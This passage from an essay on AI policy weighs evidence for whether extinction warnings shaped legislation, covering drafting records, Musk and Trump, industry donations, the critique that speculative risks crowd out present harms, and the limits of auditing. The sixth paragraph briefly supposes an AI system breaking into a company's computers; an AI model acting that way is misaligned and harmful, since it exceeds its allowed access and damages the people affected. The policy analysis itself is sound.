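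Politicians' own accounts are useful but not enough. A senator who says that Coxon changed her mind may be right, or may be attaching an old proposal to the week's biggest story. Her earlier speeches would help show which, and drafting records would be better evidence. Suppose a bill's August draft requires only audits, its late September draft adds a pause, and a staff memo written between the two cites Coxon's thread. That would be strong evidence that his words changed the bill, especially if the memo did not also cite the hacking.

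Being close to politicians is much weaker evidence of influence. Bareis and colleagues call Musk's alliance with Trump "perhaps the most striking example" of existential-risk thinking meeting political power, because Musk had warned about AI since 2014. But Trump began his second term by revoking his predecessor's order on AI oversight, and later called the danger a hoax. Musk does not seem to have persuaded him on this subject.

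Other interests may explain why the warnings changed so little. According to 财联社, the investor Michael Burry argued that Trump could not accept a slowdown because AI infrastructure construction was supporting the economy. AI executives and investors were also among the largest individual donors to a political committee aligned with Trump. Greg Brockman of OpenAI and his wife gave it $25 million in 2025.

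### Speculative threats and present harms

Some critics think the warnings have had too much influence. Bareis and colleagues cite the argument that bills like SB 1047 steered American policy towards speculative threats and away from the harm AI already does. The critics are right that lawmakers have limited time. The senior Democrat who did not want to spend staff time on AI would presumably not have wanted staff to study both the risk of extinction and discrimination by AI systems.

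Critics would need to find a measure against present harms that lawmakers delayed or dropped because of extinction warnings, though, to show that the warnings displaced other work. Something closer to the opposite happened in September 2026, when members of Congress talked about extinction but the bill that House leaders scheduled was about data centres. The EU's AI Act likewise kept its rules on uses such as hiring and credit scoring after von der Leyen quoted the statement on extinction.

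Supporters of the new rules can also reply that testing and reporting protect people now. An AI system that breaks into a company's computers does damage even if it could never threaten humanity, and a law that makes developers report such incidents helps protect others. This is a good answer for hacking, where the present harm and the feared catastrophe both involve a system doing what nobody wanted.

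Auditing is a much weaker protection against harms that companies cause on purpose or are content to allow. Under the White House accord, auditors are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. A surveillance system that tracks protesters or a hiring system built to favour younger applicants could pass that test.
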